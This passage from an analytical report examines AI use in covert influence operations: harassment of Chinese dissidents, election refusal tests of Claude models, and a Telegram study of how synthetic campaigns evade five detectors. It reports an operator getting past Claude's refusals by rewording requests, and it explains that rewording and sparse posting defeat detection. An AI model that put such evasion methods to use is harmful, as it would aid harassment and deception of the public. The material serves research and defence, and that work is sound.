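However, some of these operations aimed to frighten or silence a single person. The user described a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. A 2023 Voice of America report had described the same kind of material spreading online. The user also claimed that Chinese operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. A threat like this would rate very low on the Breakout Scale even if it worked, because only one person needs to receive it.

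According to the reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up, but OpenAI could not fully verify this. Three of the X accounts the user named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025.

The programme also tried to use platforms' rules against its targets. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not establish why. A platform that acts on complaints without checking them carefully can help an operation like this.

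### How often models refuse

Developers can measure refusals more systematically with a set of test requests than from individual cases. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the 600 harmful and legitimate requests in its election test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

The models did less well in simulated conversations that followed an influence operation's tactics step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Lower scores are to be expected, because a request that looks innocent on its own may be one step in a harmful plan.

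A failure rate of 6% is low for one attempt, but an operator can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The operator would not necessarily get a working campaign, since a response can fail the test without being much use. Repeated attempts also leave a record that may lead to a ban. Anthropic says it adds monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) when people use these models in practice.

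Later results suggest some improvement. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of election conversations. Opus 5 handled harmful requests even better with the system prompt used on Claude's website.

Anthropic has also tested whether models will run an influence campaign as agents. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and active opponents. In one of the two scenarios, the model had to run an astroturfing campaign to discourage voting. With training and safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though they would have needed substantial human direction in a real campaign.

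Much of the protection in that test therefore came from the safeguards rather than from the models' lack of ability. Operators who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed would not face that obstacle, although their models may be less capable.

Anthropic's selected cases do not provide a refusal rate to compare with these high rates. Many of the requests in those cases also resembled ordinary editing or programming, which a simulated attack may not capture. This may help explain how LKM Company produced thousands of articles using Claude. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including after it recognised one document as political defamation, but the operator reworded the requests and continued pursuing the same goal.

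There is less independent evidence. The blanket refusals of political content in InfoOps Bench show that a developer could raise its refusal rate for harmful requests by also blocking honest campaigners, so that rate means little without the refusal rate for legitimate requests. Voluntary disclosure is also uneven. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for the elections and that Google discussed generative AI on its elections page, but that no other major platform had made a public statement about generative AI in the midterms.

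### Persuasion as a tracked risk

Some developers track particular dangerous capabilities by testing for them before release and requiring stronger safeguards above a set level. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework, but kept biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

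Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic tests its models for influence operations, but passing these tests is not necessarily a condition of release. A June 2026 system card, a report on a model's testing, lists "Malicious agentic influence campaigns" under the misuse of agents in its table of contents (Anthropic). In its election update, Anthropic does not give a score that would lead it to withhold a model.

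Persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, which supports OpenAI's decision. A model's effect on opinion depends heavily on who sees its text and how long they read. An operation using a model of average persuasiveness can also do harm if a newspaper publishes its articles. A company can respond to these circumstances with usage rules and investigations, but not with a single persuasion score.

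This argument supports dropping persuasion scores as the main test, but it is weaker as a case against tracking influence operations as a whole, because a developer can test before release whether a model can plan a campaign, manage personas and respond to moderation. If a new model were suddenly much better at these tasks, the developer would have reason to strengthen monitoring before operators discovered the improvement.

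### A test of detection on Telegram

Once posts are public, other people can look for the network behind them. They rarely know which accounts belong to an operation, so they struggle to measure how many they miss. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own campaigns to a copy of real data from Telegram, a messaging service with public channels that broadcast to subscribers. They posted nothing to Telegram itself.

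The data contained 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. A typical synthetic campaign had ten channels and lasted two weeks. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, along with posts promoting the campaign's message. A language model wrote all the posts. The campaigns' messages were about invented organisations or vague rumours, such as the opening of a new humanitarian corridor.

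Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried five detectors. One looked for channels that posted identical text within an hour of each other, another for channels that shared the same link within an hour, and a third for channels that repeatedly posted in the same two-minute periods. The fourth compared the words in posts, and the fifth compared their meaning, using software that can match an English sentence with its Russian translation.

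The table gives results for ten-channel campaigns without links. The first four columns of figures show the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the average number of campaign channels among the ten channels with the highest scores for similar meaning.

| Campaign | Identical text | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Correct in top ten |
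|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied posts, close together in time | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded posts, close together in time | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded posts, spread over hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| English and Russian posts, spread over hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded rumours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Rumours in each channel's own voice, one a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

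Rewording defeats the identical-text detector because it leaves no copies to count. Comparing meaning can still find the posts, even across two languages, because they make the same claim. Detection by timing works well when channels post within minutes of one another, but no better than chance when they post hours apart. The link detector worked only if the campaign's posts shared a link, in which case it was perfect.

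In the first four campaigns, each channel published four campaign posts a day. The last two published only one, which made them much harder to find. The formula shows why. For channels A and B, the strength of the connection is

w = c / √(n_A × n_B)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of original posts on each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest connections.

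Suppose every campaign post matches its counterpart on each of the other campaign channels, and no other posts match. A channel with four campaign posts and ten ordinary posts a day has connections of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of about 1.43. With one campaign post a day, its connections fall to 1/11, or 0.09, and its score to about 0.45. In a week of real data without any campaign, the median score was 0.14, but one channel in ten scored above 0.44. A campaign that posts once a day on each channel would therefore be hard to distinguish from the real channels that most resemble one another.

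The probabilities in the table can also make detection look easier than it is. In the campaign where each channel posted one rumour a day in its own voice, a campaign channel outscored a real one 87% of the time. But to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, an investigator would catch eight and wrongly flag about 32, so four-fifths of the flagged channels would be real. For campaigns with four posts a day, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.3%.

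The mistakes were spread unevenly across political groups. For the same quiet campaign, the detector that compared meaning flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. But during the war between Iran and Israel, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Both detectors tended to flag channels that relay the same sources. An investigator who treats the resulting similarity as proof of a covert campaign could accuse a whole political community.

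In a second experiment, the campaigns ran inside a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. All five detectors failed. The probability for the detector based on similar meaning fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. Some simulated channels also repeated a campaign's claims after seeing its posts, and the detector wrongly flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

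Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns may become harder to find as ordinary people use language models for more of their own writing. The simulation probably exaggerates this danger, because a single model wrote for every channel. Real people use different models, edit the results and have different things to say.

The experiment is a good test of what outside researchers can find from public posts. Its detectors used no private data about logins or devices, so the results are a poor guide to what platforms can find. The campaigns were also invented and used new channels, whereas real operators may buy old accounts or employ people to make their accounts look authentic.

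### Traces beyond the text

Shared infrastructure can reveal a network's common origin even when its text has been reworded. LKM Company's roughly 70 news sites looked independent, but the company had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment. Anthropic's investigators used this infrastructure to connect the sites to one operator. Most of the accounts that commented on the articles also dated from June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared.

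The Takaichi campaign left similar traces. Its accounts' creation dates clustered in late October. One X account that used the hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. OpenAI used this overlap to connect the campaign to earlier harassment.

These traces can also have innocent explanations. Thousands of unrelated websites may use the same hosting company, and many genuine supporters open accounts during an election. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence than a shared hosting company because it suggests that one operator manages the sites. Investigators can be even more confident when the infrastructure, creation dates and posting patterns all point to the same operator.

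### Moving to other models

The main argument that bans have little effect is that operators can switch to open-weight models, whose licence terms are hard to enforce against people who hide their identities. The Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and CopyCop and the agent campaigns from Iran and China also appear to have relied on open-weight models.

Operators can also return to the same service. OpenAI exposed Stop News in October 2024 but found it trying to continue the following year. The operator in Gaibandha went through 29 Claude accounts.

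An operator banned from a model loses only the advantage it had over the best replacement. If a hosted model saves an operation 100 hours of work a month and an open-weight model saves 80, a ban from the hosted model adds 20 hours of work a month, plus the time it takes to switch. Musser's estimates similarly implied that monitoring would add little to a large operation's costs if it had a good alternative. As open-weight models improve, the loss from a ban will probably shrink for text, though it may remain larger for complicated work by agents.

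Not all operators have switched, however. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two groups from China that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology, even though Chinese models were available and they had to hide their location to use an American one. OpenAI could not determine why. The groups may have preferred ChatGPT's English, found it more convenient, or used it out of habit. They accepted a risk of exposure that they could have avoided by running a model themselves, so losing ChatGPT was presumably a disadvantage to them.

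The stronger reply is that monitoring produces intelligence as well as hindering operators. OpenAI's investigation of AI-generated social media posts led it to expose the International Burke Institute, even though its models had not helped create most of the institute's website. The Chinese user's status reports revealed far more than the public posts about Takaichi could have. Developers can pass such findings to platforms, which can remove accounts even if the operators have changed models.

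This benefit depends on operators continuing to use services that someone monitors. If bans drove every serious operator to open-weight models, developers could no longer see how operations are planned. They therefore have a reason to investigate the wider network before closing an account, when the delay is unlikely to do much harm. This does not justify letting known operators continue indefinitely, because every extra week of access may help them harass someone or build an audience.

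Premise 5 is therefore true if it means that developers cannot reliably keep operators from using AI, but less certain if it means that enforcement doesn't reduce the effect of their operations. The account removals in the Takaichi campaign and the early ban on LKM Company may have prevented some influence, but nobody can say how much.

When an operation relies on social media, removing its accounts there probably damages it more than banning it from a language model. An operator can download another model in an afternoon, but an account's followers are much harder to replace. Removing accounts does little against a broadcaster with its own transmitter or an article that a newspaper has already published.
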